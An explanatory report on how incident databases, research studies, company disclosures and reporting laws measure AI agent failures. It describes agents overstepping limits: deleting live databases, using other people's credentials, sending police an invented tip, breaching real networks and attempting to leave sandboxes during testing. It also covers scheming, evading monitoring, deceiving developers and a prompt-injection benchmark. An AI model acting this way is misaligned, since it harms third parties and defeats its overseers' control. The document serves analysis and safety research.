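The two repositories had 30 different incidents between them, so if the total was about 53, about 23 were missing from both. This estimate is very rough because only six incidents appeared in both repositories. Four matches would have given a total of 80, and nine would have given 36.

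However, the two repositories don't find incidents independently, because both draw on media reports. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

Suppose 100 incidents happen and the press covers 40 of them. Each repository independently picks up half of those 40, so each has 20 incidents, and they share 10. The formula gives 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40, which is the number of incidents the press covered. The other 60, such as failures that companies kept private, do not affect the result.

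Other problems make the estimate too high. AIAAIC accepts controversies that the AIID's editors might reject, and any entry they would reject can never have a match in the AIID. If four of AIAAIC's 20 entries were ones the AIID would reject, the calculation should use the other 16, which would give an estimate of about 43.

Comparing only titles also misses matches. The AIID might use "chatbot" or a product name in its title for an incident where AIAAIC uses "agent". If this happened with two of AIAAIC's incidents, the AIID's list should have 18 entries and the overlap should be eight, which would give an estimate of 45.

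The search method can matter even more. Wang and colleagues' full search produced 979 entries but only 29 duplicates. The same formula applied to those figures gives more than 7,000 candidate incidents, almost twice the number of entries of every kind in the two repositories. Some of that total may be real, but the team built its list of agent products from AIAAIC alone, so many incidents recorded in both repositories probably turned up in only one half of the search.

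The biases work in opposite directions and nobody has measured their size, so the figure of 53 could be too high or too low. Even so, the two repositories are unlikely to have found nearly every publicly reported agent incident, since each had missed more than half of the incidents the other had recorded.

### A fivefold rise in reports of scheming

Trends in the number of reports match trends in the number of failures only if the share of failures reported stays constant. If a database always receives reports of 5% of deletions, twice as many records means twice as many deletions, but it is hard to know whether the share has stayed at 5%.

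In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) made an unusually careful attempt to deal with this. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute paid for the project. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the developer or user intends. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which has to meet only one half of that definition, so an agent that openly disobeys an instruction can qualify.

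They looked for people who had posted on X (formerly Twitter) between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 with evidence of an AI system's behaviour. They didn't rely on news stories, which tend to miss technical incidents that injure nobody.

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Search for posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 posts |
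| A cheap language model removes posts that are clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 scores the evidence from 0 to 9, and posts with at least 5 stay in | 895 posts |
| The researchers merge posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

The paper's abstract calls the 183,420 posts "transcripts", but the search required only an image or a chat link, so some posts may show something else. The paper reports that the AIID had only a small fraction of the incidents it collected. Press-based databases therefore seem to miss many of these cases, as the 60 uncovered incidents suggest.

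The count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. To check whether people were just talking more about AI, Shaffer Shane and colleagues tracked two other series over the same period. The number of posts that passed the first filter grew 1.7-fold, from about 31,000 a month to 53,000, and the number that combined AI with any negative reaction grew 1.3-fold. The share of filtered posts that contained good evidence of an incident roughly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%.

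General discussion of AI therefore explains only part of the rise. But both series measure how much people posted, not how much they used agents. OpenClaw, which ran the agents that deleted Summer Yue's email and attacked Scott Shambaugh, came out in November 2025, and several companies released models better suited to agents during the same months. Someone who switches from a chatbot to an agent may not post about AI any more often, but now has software that can delete files. If agent use grew fivefold, the rate of incidents per run may not have changed.

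Users may also have learned what to capture from screenshots of misbehaving agents that went viral, so that more of their posts met the evidence threshold. The rise is highly statistically significant, which means only that it was too large to be day-to-day chance. The test can't show whether agents behaved worse, more agents were in use, or users posted better screenshots.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge all this, writing that a true measure of how prone models are to scheming would need the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't. The total number of incidents very probably rose, if only because more people were using agents, but it is still unknown whether any given run became riskier.

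The scoring also makes the total uncertain, though it probably doesn't explain the rise. About three quarters of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted, so a slightly stricter model would have produced a much smaller total. The model agreed fairly well with the consensus of two human reviewers on 52 posts. But 52 posts are too few to reveal whether it wrongly accepts, say, one irrelevant post in 1,000, which would be enough to produce about 180 of the 895. Such errors should grow only as fast as the number of posts, which rose 1.7 times, so they would make the true rise look smaller.

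The researchers also merged posts inconsistently. They correctly combined 112 posts about Yue's inbox into one incident, but counted two posts about Replit's deletion of a live database, one from October and one from December, as separate incidents. The October post described the loss of more than 1,200 executive records during a code freeze, which matches Jason Lemkin's case from July 2025, three months before the study period began. The counts therefore partly reflect when people posted about an incident rather than when it happened.

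The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has continued the project as the Loss of Control Observatory. According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 (5.3 a day) and 306 in July (9.9 a day). The June rate was about half that of the last month of the original study. If these figures reflected how agents behaved, their failure rate would have roughly halved by June and then roughly doubled in July.

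A change in attention seems at least as likely. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on another AI company that July, and the news may have prompted people to post about their own agents. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the year's cases. A busy month for developers, or a popular new coding tool, could therefore change the total.

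The size of the increase also depends on the dates chosen. From the first month of the study, the daily rate rose 4.9 times by March 2026 but only 2.6 times by June. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) illustrates its headline with the July figure, but July's daily rate was below the March peak of 10.5 that Sina gives. The record was set in the 30 days up to 7 August, which averaged 11.3 a day.

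These news reports then fed into another incident count. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is an entry in the organisation's incident monitor about the observatory's July total. The entry adds one to the OECD's count even though it only describes that total, and some of the incidents in the total may already have their own entries.

The OECD's figures also show how much a trend can depend on what the researcher divides by. The OECD notes on its monitor's page that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend shows whether AI is becoming more or less dangerous, because the volume of AI news does not measure how much people use AI.

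Databases that humans edit can also add incidents months after they happen. Atherton (2025) explains that some of the incidents the AI Incident Database (AIID) logged between August and October 2025 had surfaced late or had waited to be processed. The AIID also lists a March 2026 data exposure at Meta among the incidents it added between May and July. A chart by date of entry therefore partly reflects how busy the editors were. A chart by date of event avoids this, but its latest months are always incomplete, so a steady rate of incidents will seem to fall at the end.

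### Voluntary reports in aviation

Aviation has had this problem for decades. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others about anything they think compromised safety. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, funds the system and offers limited immunity from penalties to people who report within ten days. NASA removes identifying details before adding a report to the database.

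Aviation safety reports are collected under much better conditions than the reports in AI databases. The people who file them are mostly trained professionals who saw or took part in the events they describe, and they have a personal reason to report. Even so, the FAA advises that the aviation reports "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends".

Some people don't know that NASA's aviation reporting system exists. Some groups in aviation are much more motivated to report than others, and people are influenced by how serious an event seemed. Each of these factors affects the chance that an event is reported, and the effect varies by type of event. NASA also doesn't investigate most of the reports, and their details can be wrong. According to the FAA, even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight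 recorder's data.

The same caution applies to small collections on a single subject. Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report* describes a set of 50 reports about drones, which NASA published with a warning that voluntary reports make it difficult to infer how common a problem is. The article still notes that the set contains no reports of sinister drones over New Jersey, despite a wave of alleged sightings there. Their absence from 50 voluntary reports is weak evidence that the sightings were nonsense, though they may well have been.

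NASA also tried to measure rates directly, through the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. Interviewers telephoned a sample of pilots and asked how many events of various kinds they had experienced and how many hours they had flown. In principle, this solves both problems, because the sample includes pilots who would never have sent in a report, and the hours flown provide the denominator for a rate.

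The survey still failed to produce reliable rates. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the sample over-represented wide-body aircraft because of how the project selected pilots. A substantial share of the answers about events and flying time also gave implausibly large numbers. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) covered a report that advised against using the results to measure rates or trends in safety.

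A similar survey of people who use AI agents would face the same difficulties, and it would also miss any failure the users didn't notice, however well the interviewer chose the sample. This is less of a problem with pilots, who usually know when something has gone wrong with a flight.

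## What failure databases can show

A single public report can prove that a failure is possible, although nobody can calculate a failure rate from a collection of such reports. In July 2025, a commercial coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze that its user, Jason Lemkin, had ordered. The case showed companies that an agent could do this, which they might not have assumed before, and it would have shown this even if editors had missed every other failure that year.

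A report is evidence of an agent failure only if the event happened and the agent caused it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to compare 253 reports of agent failures with the most detailed source available for each, such as a company's postmortem or the victim's account. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. They couldn't confirm seven, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of these, an AI agent was reported in a headline to have deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. The basic claim was usually right, though three in ten reports had some detail wrong.

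### Showing how a failure happened

A detailed case can also show how a failure happened, if it describes the steps that led to it. Press reports often name a cause without testing it. Wang, Alam and colleagues therefore rebuilt 96 incidents as 108 offline tests. Each test normally has one version with the reported cause and a control version without it. A program then checks whether the harm occurred.

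The Replit deletion reportedly happened because development work and the live site shared a database. In the rebuilt version, the software's automatic checks recreate a table in that shared database, so an agent that runs them after fixing a bug wipes 1,206 live records. In the control version, the checks use a temporary database. Five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek wiped the live records in about half of their runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs.

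This is good evidence that a shared database can lead to such a deletion, but weaker evidence about what happened to Lemkin. In SaaStr's account, the data was lost in a different way, when the agent ran destructive commands after some queries returned no results. The result also depended on the software around the model. When the researchers ran the same test on two real coding products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, both asked for permission because of the freeze and deleted nothing in three runs each.

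Across all the tests, the five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs that included the blamed cause and in at most 1% of control runs. The paper's headline figure is that Wang, Alam and colleagues reproduced the harm in 89% of their 108 tests. The five models did so at first in only 57 of these tests (53%), and another 39 needed an older or weaker model, or changes such as more time for the agent. In one rebuilt case, an agent had given away about $441,000 in cryptocurrency. None of the five models repeated this, but the older and much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did. Even when a record proves that a mistake was possible at the time, today's agents might not make it.

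Twelve tests never reproduced the harm. Seven of them involved deletions or cloud systems, including a version of the Amazon outage. The reports behind these seven describe the harmful command but little of what the agent had read and done before it, so the public record isn't detailed enough to establish how those failures happened.

### Checking whether a list of categories is complete

A single failure that fits none of the categories in a list shows that the list is incomplete, even if the failure comes from an unrepresentative collection. Showing that a list is complete is harder. All 23 incidents that Wang, Xiao and colleagues had missed fitted their twelve failure modes, but an editor had already recorded them all, so failures that never reach the press could still need a new failure mode.

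The result also depends on how broad the categories are. Wang, Alam and colleagues sorted 199 incidents by nine causes and ten settings, such as coding or payments. Of the 90 possible combinations, 38 contained at least one incident and 14 contained exactly one. A statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate uses these single cases to estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a kind not yet in the collection:

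chance of a new combination ≈ 14 ÷ 199 ≈ 7%

About one in 14 new incidents should therefore fall into a combination that the catalogue lacks, if new incidents reach the researchers the same way the old ones did.

None of the twelve failure modes has only one incident (the rarest has 38), so the same rule gives a chance of about zero. This is partly because the researchers drew up the modes to fit the incidents, and would probably have merged any mode with only one incident into another. A list of broad categories is easier to complete but less useful to somebody designing a test. "Boundary violation", for example, covers both an unwanted purchase of eggs and an attack on a volunteer's reputation.

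### The audit of InjecAgent

Test designers can also check a varied collection for failures that their tests leave out. InjecAgent, a 2024 test suite for prompt injection, was designed this way. In each case, the user asks the agent to do something with a tool, and the tool's reply contains an attacker's instruction. The suite combines each of 17 tools that a user might need with each of 62 attacks, for a total of 1,054 cases.

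Kumar and colleagues first looked at what triggers the failure. All 1,054 cases depend on an attacker's text in a tool's reply, so they all belong to indirect prompt injection, one of the registry's eight trigger families.

Kumar and colleagues then looked at where the agent works. The registry has twelve kinds of deployment, including coding agents, browser agents and multi-agent systems. InjecAgent runs everything in one generic harness, so on a strict count it covers only one kind. Kumar and colleagues used a more generous test and asked what sort of product would offer each of the 17 tools. They published the number of cases for each kind of deployment. Each tool appears in 62 cases, so dividing by 62 gives the number of tools.

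| Kind of deployment | User tools | Cases | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise assistant | 7 | 434 | 41.2% |
| Browser agent | 7 | 434 | 41.2% |
| Coding agent | 3 | 186 | 17.6% |
| The other nine kinds | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, and the InjecAgent suite covers none of them.

The figure of 92 makes the gap look larger than it is for software agents. By the registry's published counts, 44 of these records concern physical systems without generative AI. In another 10, the AI system didn't take the harmful action itself. That leaves 38 in which a generative agent acted. The gap would exist even with only one such record, because an agent could get a perfect score on InjecAgent and then delete a database without an attacker's help. InjecAgent's developers built it to test prompt injection, so this isn't a fault in the benchmark.

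The number of records of each kind doesn't show how to divide a testing budget. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts don't determine which tests should come first, and a second collection supports the warning because its share of incidents without an attacker differs. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang, Alam and colleagues catalogued, 62 (86%) had no attacker. Among the registry's records of realized harm by generative agents that acted, 34 of 81 (42%) had none.

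The first collection suggests that accidents matter far more than attacks, while the second suggests that attacks matter slightly more. The teams covered different years and used different rules for what to include, and neither percentage describes agents in general. The counts also don't show how much damage each failure caused or whether existing tests already cover it.

### Later tests of mistakes without an attacker

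Several newer test suites cover destructive mistakes that agents make without an attacker, and most appeared in 2026. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 sets of tests published since 2023 and found that the field concentrates on risks from outside the agent. One earlier exception is ToolEmu, among the first suites, which tested ordinary mistakes with tools. Even the safest agent it tested failed 23.9% of the time. Another is BLIND-ACT, from 2025, which tested whether agents that operate a computer cause harm during harmless tasks.

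*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes tests of this kind as a separate class. In one example, an agent changes the login rules for a whole computer when it should have configured a single user.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, built 500 scenarios in which a user makes a harmless request. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is the only copy of the live system's credentials. Three of the four coding products they tested destroyed the credentials.

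Their most useful result for writing such tests is that Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of cases when the researchers removed only that passage. Users rarely list permissions, so a test that does probably makes an agent look safer than it is. The harness also mattered a good deal. OpenHands, which stops to ask the user, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products.

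In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave six small models tasks such as clearing out old test data on nine database systems. A few of the tasks contained a malicious instruction. With default settings, the share of trials with permanent loss of protected records ranged from zero on Apache Cassandra, which saves a copy before deleting a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. However, in more than half of the trials with losses, the agent destroyed only a backup copy. The researchers had also cleared a MySQL log that might have helped with recovery.

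Two other suites are designed to be more realistic. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses vague but harmless requests, such as asking an agent to prepare a directory for a clean run. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut off real coding sessions partway and had another model continue them as the user. When an agent's own login failed, it used a colleague's credentials in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100, depending on the model. The PocketOS deletion began similarly, with an agent using a token from an unrelated file.

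Qu and colleagues published their tests in May 2026, about four months before Kumar and colleagues published the InjecAgent audit, so at least some test designers had noticed the gap without help from the registry.

### Whether databases change practice

Railway decided to let customers undo deletions made through its API and named PocketOS as the reason, so this is a well-documented example of a recorded failure changing a product.

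Publicity, or simply a customer's complaint, is much more likely than any database to have prompted Railway's change. Railway was already involved in the incident and didn't need a catalogue to learn about it. It announced no change after another customer's loss about eleven days earlier, but announced one after Jer Crane's account of the incident had attracted wide attention. Two losses in a fortnight might have been enough to prompt the change without that attention.

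Test designers also seem to rely mainly on original sources. For the Replit and PocketOS deletions, Qu and colleagues cite posts by the two companies' heads and a news story. Kaya and colleagues, who drew some of their 22 standard mistakes from real incidents, also cite first-hand accounts. Wang, Alam and colleagues, however, cite the AI Incident Database for details of the Replit case, so a database entry contributed to at least one test. Kumar and colleagues write that their registry already supplies scenarios for testing agents against attacks, but they don't name a product that changed as a result.

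The evidence on regulation is less direct. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes the AI Incident Database as part of regulatory and educational practice. It cites one study of the database's role in shaping regulation and another of its use in classrooms, but neither description identifies a rule that changed because of an entry. OpenAI lists avoiding "data-destructive actions" among the safety measures specific to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The Replit case involved the same risk, but the list alone doesn't show what prompted the measure.

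Sidhu and colleagues point out that collecting incidents doesn't by itself reduce risk. Databases may have a slower influence by keeping cases easy to find after news coverage has ended, but this would be hard to document.

### Spending money without a ranking of risks

Failure databases can't rank risks, so they can't guide expensive spending decisions. If a company can afford only one of two major redesigns, it can't tell from public records which would prevent more damage.

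Many precautions are cheap enough that a company doesn't need a precise failure rate to justify them. Suppose an engineer reads about PocketOS and spends a day, costing $1,000, searching the company's files for tokens that could delete its live database. If a deletion would cost $200,000, the search is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing one (1,000 ÷ 200,000). If the engineer finds such a token where a coding agent can read it, the company has a weakness to fix, however rare such failures are elsewhere. A $100,000 redesign would need more than a 50% chance of preventing the same loss, and the company would want much better evidence before paying for it.

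Records can also reveal weaknesses in a proposed safeguard. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) checks an insurance scheme against nine reported incidents. One of the scheme's rules requires recorded approval for destructive actions. The rule could have identified the Replit deletion as a violation if the provider had labelled the database tool as destructive. It could also have identified each unapproved deletion in Summer Yue's inbox if the agent had used a dedicated tool for deleting email and the harness had recorded her consent. If the agent had used general shell commands, the rule could have flagged an unapproved command but not the emails it deleted. One incident is enough to show the designers this limit, although the nine can't show how often agents delete things through shell commands.

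*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits, and 42% of the reports involve harm outside the project the agent was working on, such as damage to system files or leaked passwords. The true share among all incidents could be very different, but the reports show that a company that protects only its project folders leaves system files and passwords exposed.

People who know about a hazard, for example from a past incident, can also warn the agent about it. In the tests that each model had failed most often, Wang, Alam and colleagues followed every tool result with a note naming the hazard and its consequence. In the Replit test, for example, they warned that running the checks would delete the live database. Without a note, the five models caused harm in 85% to 98% of runs. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 run out of 40, and the others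 in at most 62%. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, the models caused harm in 83% to 98% of runs.

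## What logs, company disclosures and compulsory reports add

Public reports seldom cover what an agent read and did before it failed, but the companies that run agents often have this information in their logs. In 2026 Anthropic and a UK government institute published some findings from their logs. Laws in the EU and California now require some developers to report the most serious failures.

### The evidence needed to explain a failure

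Besides sorting causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, Ezell and colleagues list the evidence an investigator would need to test for them:

- activity logs, which contain everything that went into and came out of the model and each part of the harness, with times;
- system documentation and access, including the exact version of the model, a history of changes and, in serious cases, a chance to run the same system again;
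- tool information, such as what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access to it and which errors it returned.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move her dentist's appointment to next week, and the agent tells her it is now on Tuesday at ten. When she arrives, the practice has no booking for her. It had offered her the slot by email if she confirmed by noon on Monday, but received no confirmation.

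| Possible cause | Type of factor | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| An update made the harness cut long emails short, so the model never received the condition | System | The harness's change history, and the email as the model received it |
| The agent sent a confirmation, but the email service lost it without returning an error | Contextual | The agent's tool call, and the email service's own records |
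| The model received the whole email and treated the offer as a booking | Cognitive | The model's full input, its written reasoning and its next action |

The patient knows only that she has no appointment, which fits all three explanations. The developer of the harness, the email service and the company that runs the model may also each hold part of the evidence.

Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors further, into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. The model might overlook the condition, misread it, decide that confirming could wait, or send the confirmation to the wrong address. These labels describe behaviour and don't imply that a model thinks like a person. The model's written reasoning can help tell these errors apart, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Rerunning the job with one thing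 changed is usually a better test.

They also tried the framework on the email attack against Microsoft 365 Copilot. From public information, they established that the harness had failed to filter out the malicious email. Only Microsoft had the logs, so they couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the attacker's text for a request from the user, or had recognised it as suspicious and complied anyway. These two failures would need different fixes.

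Most public records have similar gaps. The Agent Incident Registry has no tool-access data for any of its 487 records, and for 390 of them it has no information on whether a safeguard worked.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and that one of the pages had a police tip form.

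According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the site contained no description of the killer.

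In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the gap in the instructions was a contextual factor and the invented sighting was a cognitive error. Anthropic could identify both because it had the instructions and the record of what the model did. A police officer who read only the tip would probably have blamed a human hoaxer.

The tip seems to have done no harm. It never reached the police, who found it marked as spam in the website's records. They learned about it only when Anthropic told them, 81 days after the event. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date as 7 October. Bot Mutiny quotes the police as calling the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

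Without Anthropic's disclosure, this event would almost certainly never have entered a public database. Whether it belongs in one is still debatable. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms but usually not events that a built-in safeguard stopped, and the spam filter that stopped this one was part of the website, not the agent.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report groups the cases into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction on data, and getting around limits on a web tool. Most of the cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", where the model can't complete a task as given and works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

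Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". This is plausible for the police tip, where the police have confirmed the main facts. The other cases are harder for outsiders to check because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding names is reasonable, but if one of these organisations later publishes its own account, a database editor could easily record the same event twice.

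### One security incident, ten runs and nineteen actions

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a routine test of whether agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out what the models could do if somebody misused them. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action aimed at real people or organisations.

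Scientific American reported 19 such actions across the 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Seven models took part, so the other five took none that AISI counted. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison, the attempts were unsuccessful and, as far as AISI knew, caused no real-world harm.

AISI therefore recorded one security incident, 10 runs and 19 actions, while a public database would probably have one record. AISI also published the total number of runs, so a reader can calculate a rate of 8% (10 of 122 runs). That rate comes from attack exercises with weakened safeguards, and it averages one model that repeatedly overstepped with five that didn't, so it would be a bad estimate of how often an office assistant oversteps.

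The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. Using ordinary network monitoring, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the 28th and contained the problem within about an hour. The earliest actions may therefore have gone unnoticed for up to three days. AISI published its account a week later.

### How the denominator grew from 141,006 to 481 million

Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI agents had attacked another company. Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' networks. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the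 internet.

Anthropic later searched far more material. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports four cases, all in tests built by the same partner.

The 141,006 cybersecurity runs are a better denominator for the four cases than the 481 million transcripts in the large search, though even these runs include many without an accidental connection. Dividing by 481 million gives about one case per 120 million transcripts, but far fewer transcripts carried the risk, because in vast numbers of them the agent presumably had no reason to attack anything or no internet connection to do it with. The large search is still useful as evidence that the problem wasn't widespread elsewhere.

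The logs also allowed Anthropic to test whether false instructions explained the attacks. The instructions had described the models' environment as a simulation without internet access, and The Next Web attributes the attacks to this. Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, then ran Mythos 5 on it. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. The false instructions may have contributed, but they weren't the whole cause in this case.

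Anthropic published the transcript, so other researchers can repeat the analysis. It also argues that this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is probably right for these actions, but the false police tip came from a task unrelated to hacking.

### Reports of tens of thousands of incidents

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 26 September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, a number that came from unnamed sources. The incidents are cases in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as trying to avoid monitoring or leave a sandbox (a closed test environment).

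The count includes both successful and unsuccessful attempts, from both internal tests and real use. In some tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents weren't known to have caused real-world harm, although Mills mentions some that affected outsiders, including one in which OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

Mills argues that the large number of incidents is evidence of a problem far more complex than the public knows, but also points out that the number depends heavily on how much testing companies do. A company could double its total by running twice as many difficult tests. In one set of tests, where the task was impossible without leaving the sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave it in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 10,000 incidents would require about 670,000 runs, and companies carry out hundreds of thousands of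 test runs or more.

| Source | What it counts | Number | Amount of use examined | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Runs with unsanctioned action on the live internet | 10 | 122 runs | None known |
| Anthropic's July search | Organisations whose networks Claude entered | 3 | 141,006 runs | Unauthorised access |
| Mills | Problematic steps, including failed attempts | Tens of thousands | Not given | None known in most cases |
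| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm from AI of any kind | Numbered up to 1697 | None | Alleged or narrowly avoided |
| Agent Incident Registry | Agent failures, vulnerabilities and demonstrations | 487 | None | Realized in 184 |

If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the companies are looking at more than 40 times as many cases as the registry contains. The comparison shows how much agent misconduct leaves no public trace, but it doesn't measure the share of harmful failures that the registry has missed. Most of the companies' cases would fail the registry's rules or those of the AI Incident Database, which generally excludes errors that stay inside testing.

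METR's catalogue is a small selection from this kind of material.

Logs can also show how often failures occur in everyday work. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for its model Mythos Preview, reports that the company's automated monitoring found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses). If an agent needed 50 responses to finish a job and the violations were spread evenly, up to about 0.5% of jobs could contain one. Neither figure includes violations that the monitoring software failed to recognise.

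### Surveys of companies

Surveys also have a known denominator, the number of companies that answered. BSI, the UK's national standards body, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, both survey organisations about AI. Such surveys can reach companies that would never publish an incident under their own name.

The share of companies that have had an incident depends on how much they use agents as well as how often agents fail, so it isn't a failure rate for agents. Suppose every agent job has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an incident. If every company ran 1,000 jobs a year, about 10% of them would have at least one incident. If they all ran 10,000, the survey's figure would rise to about 63%, even though the agents were just as reliable.

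The answers also depend on what people know, remember and count as an incident. One security manager might count an attack that a filter blocked, while another might count only a loss of customer data. A senior executive may never hear about a deletion that an engineer reversed in ten minutes.

Respondents could answer more consistently if researchers asked specific questions, such as "Did an agent delete live data without permission in the past 12 months?", instead of "Did you have an AI security incident?" If researchers also asked how many jobs the company's agents ran, they could estimate the rate of incidents per job, although many respondents would have to guess the number of jobs.

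### What the law requires companies to report

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and for the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which are models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions and deadlines.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | California: frontier models |
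|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's provider | The model's developer |
| What | A "serious incident" | A "serious incident" | A "critical safety incident" |
| To whom | The national authority where it happened | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| How fast | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
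| What becomes public | No general duty to publish individual reports | No general duty to publish individual reports | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |

The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The EU planned to apply most of its rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 but has since moved to postpone many of them. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses California's definition of a critical safety incident.

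An EU "serious incident" must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's definition covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
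- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The fourth doesn't require any harm, so it could produce reports of near misses. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

Few of the best-known agent failures would qualify under either law. The deletions at Replit and PocketOS killed or injured nobody, and a coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system under the EU's rules. PocketOS's loss might count as serious harm to property if the duty for general-purpose models covered it, but the company recovered its data. The egg purchase and the false police tip fall well short of the laws' thresholds. These laws are therefore likely to improve the evidence about disasters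 much more than about ordinary failures.

The deadlines also generally start when the company becomes aware of the incident or discovers it, so they don't make a company look for failures. Even if the law had required a report on the police tip within 15 days, Anthropic could have met the deadline 81 days after the event if it had discovered the tip less than 15 days before.

### How crash reports and mileage produce a rate

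Automated vehicles are a better example of how compulsory reports can be used to calculate a failure rate. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. It publishes data from those reports, so a company can't disclose only the crashes that reflect well on its cars.

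The crash reports alone don't give a crash rate, and NHTSA warns that it hasn't adjusted them for the number of vehicles or miles driven. But some companies publish their mileage, including Waymo, which regularly reports how many miles its robotaxis have driven without a human driver.

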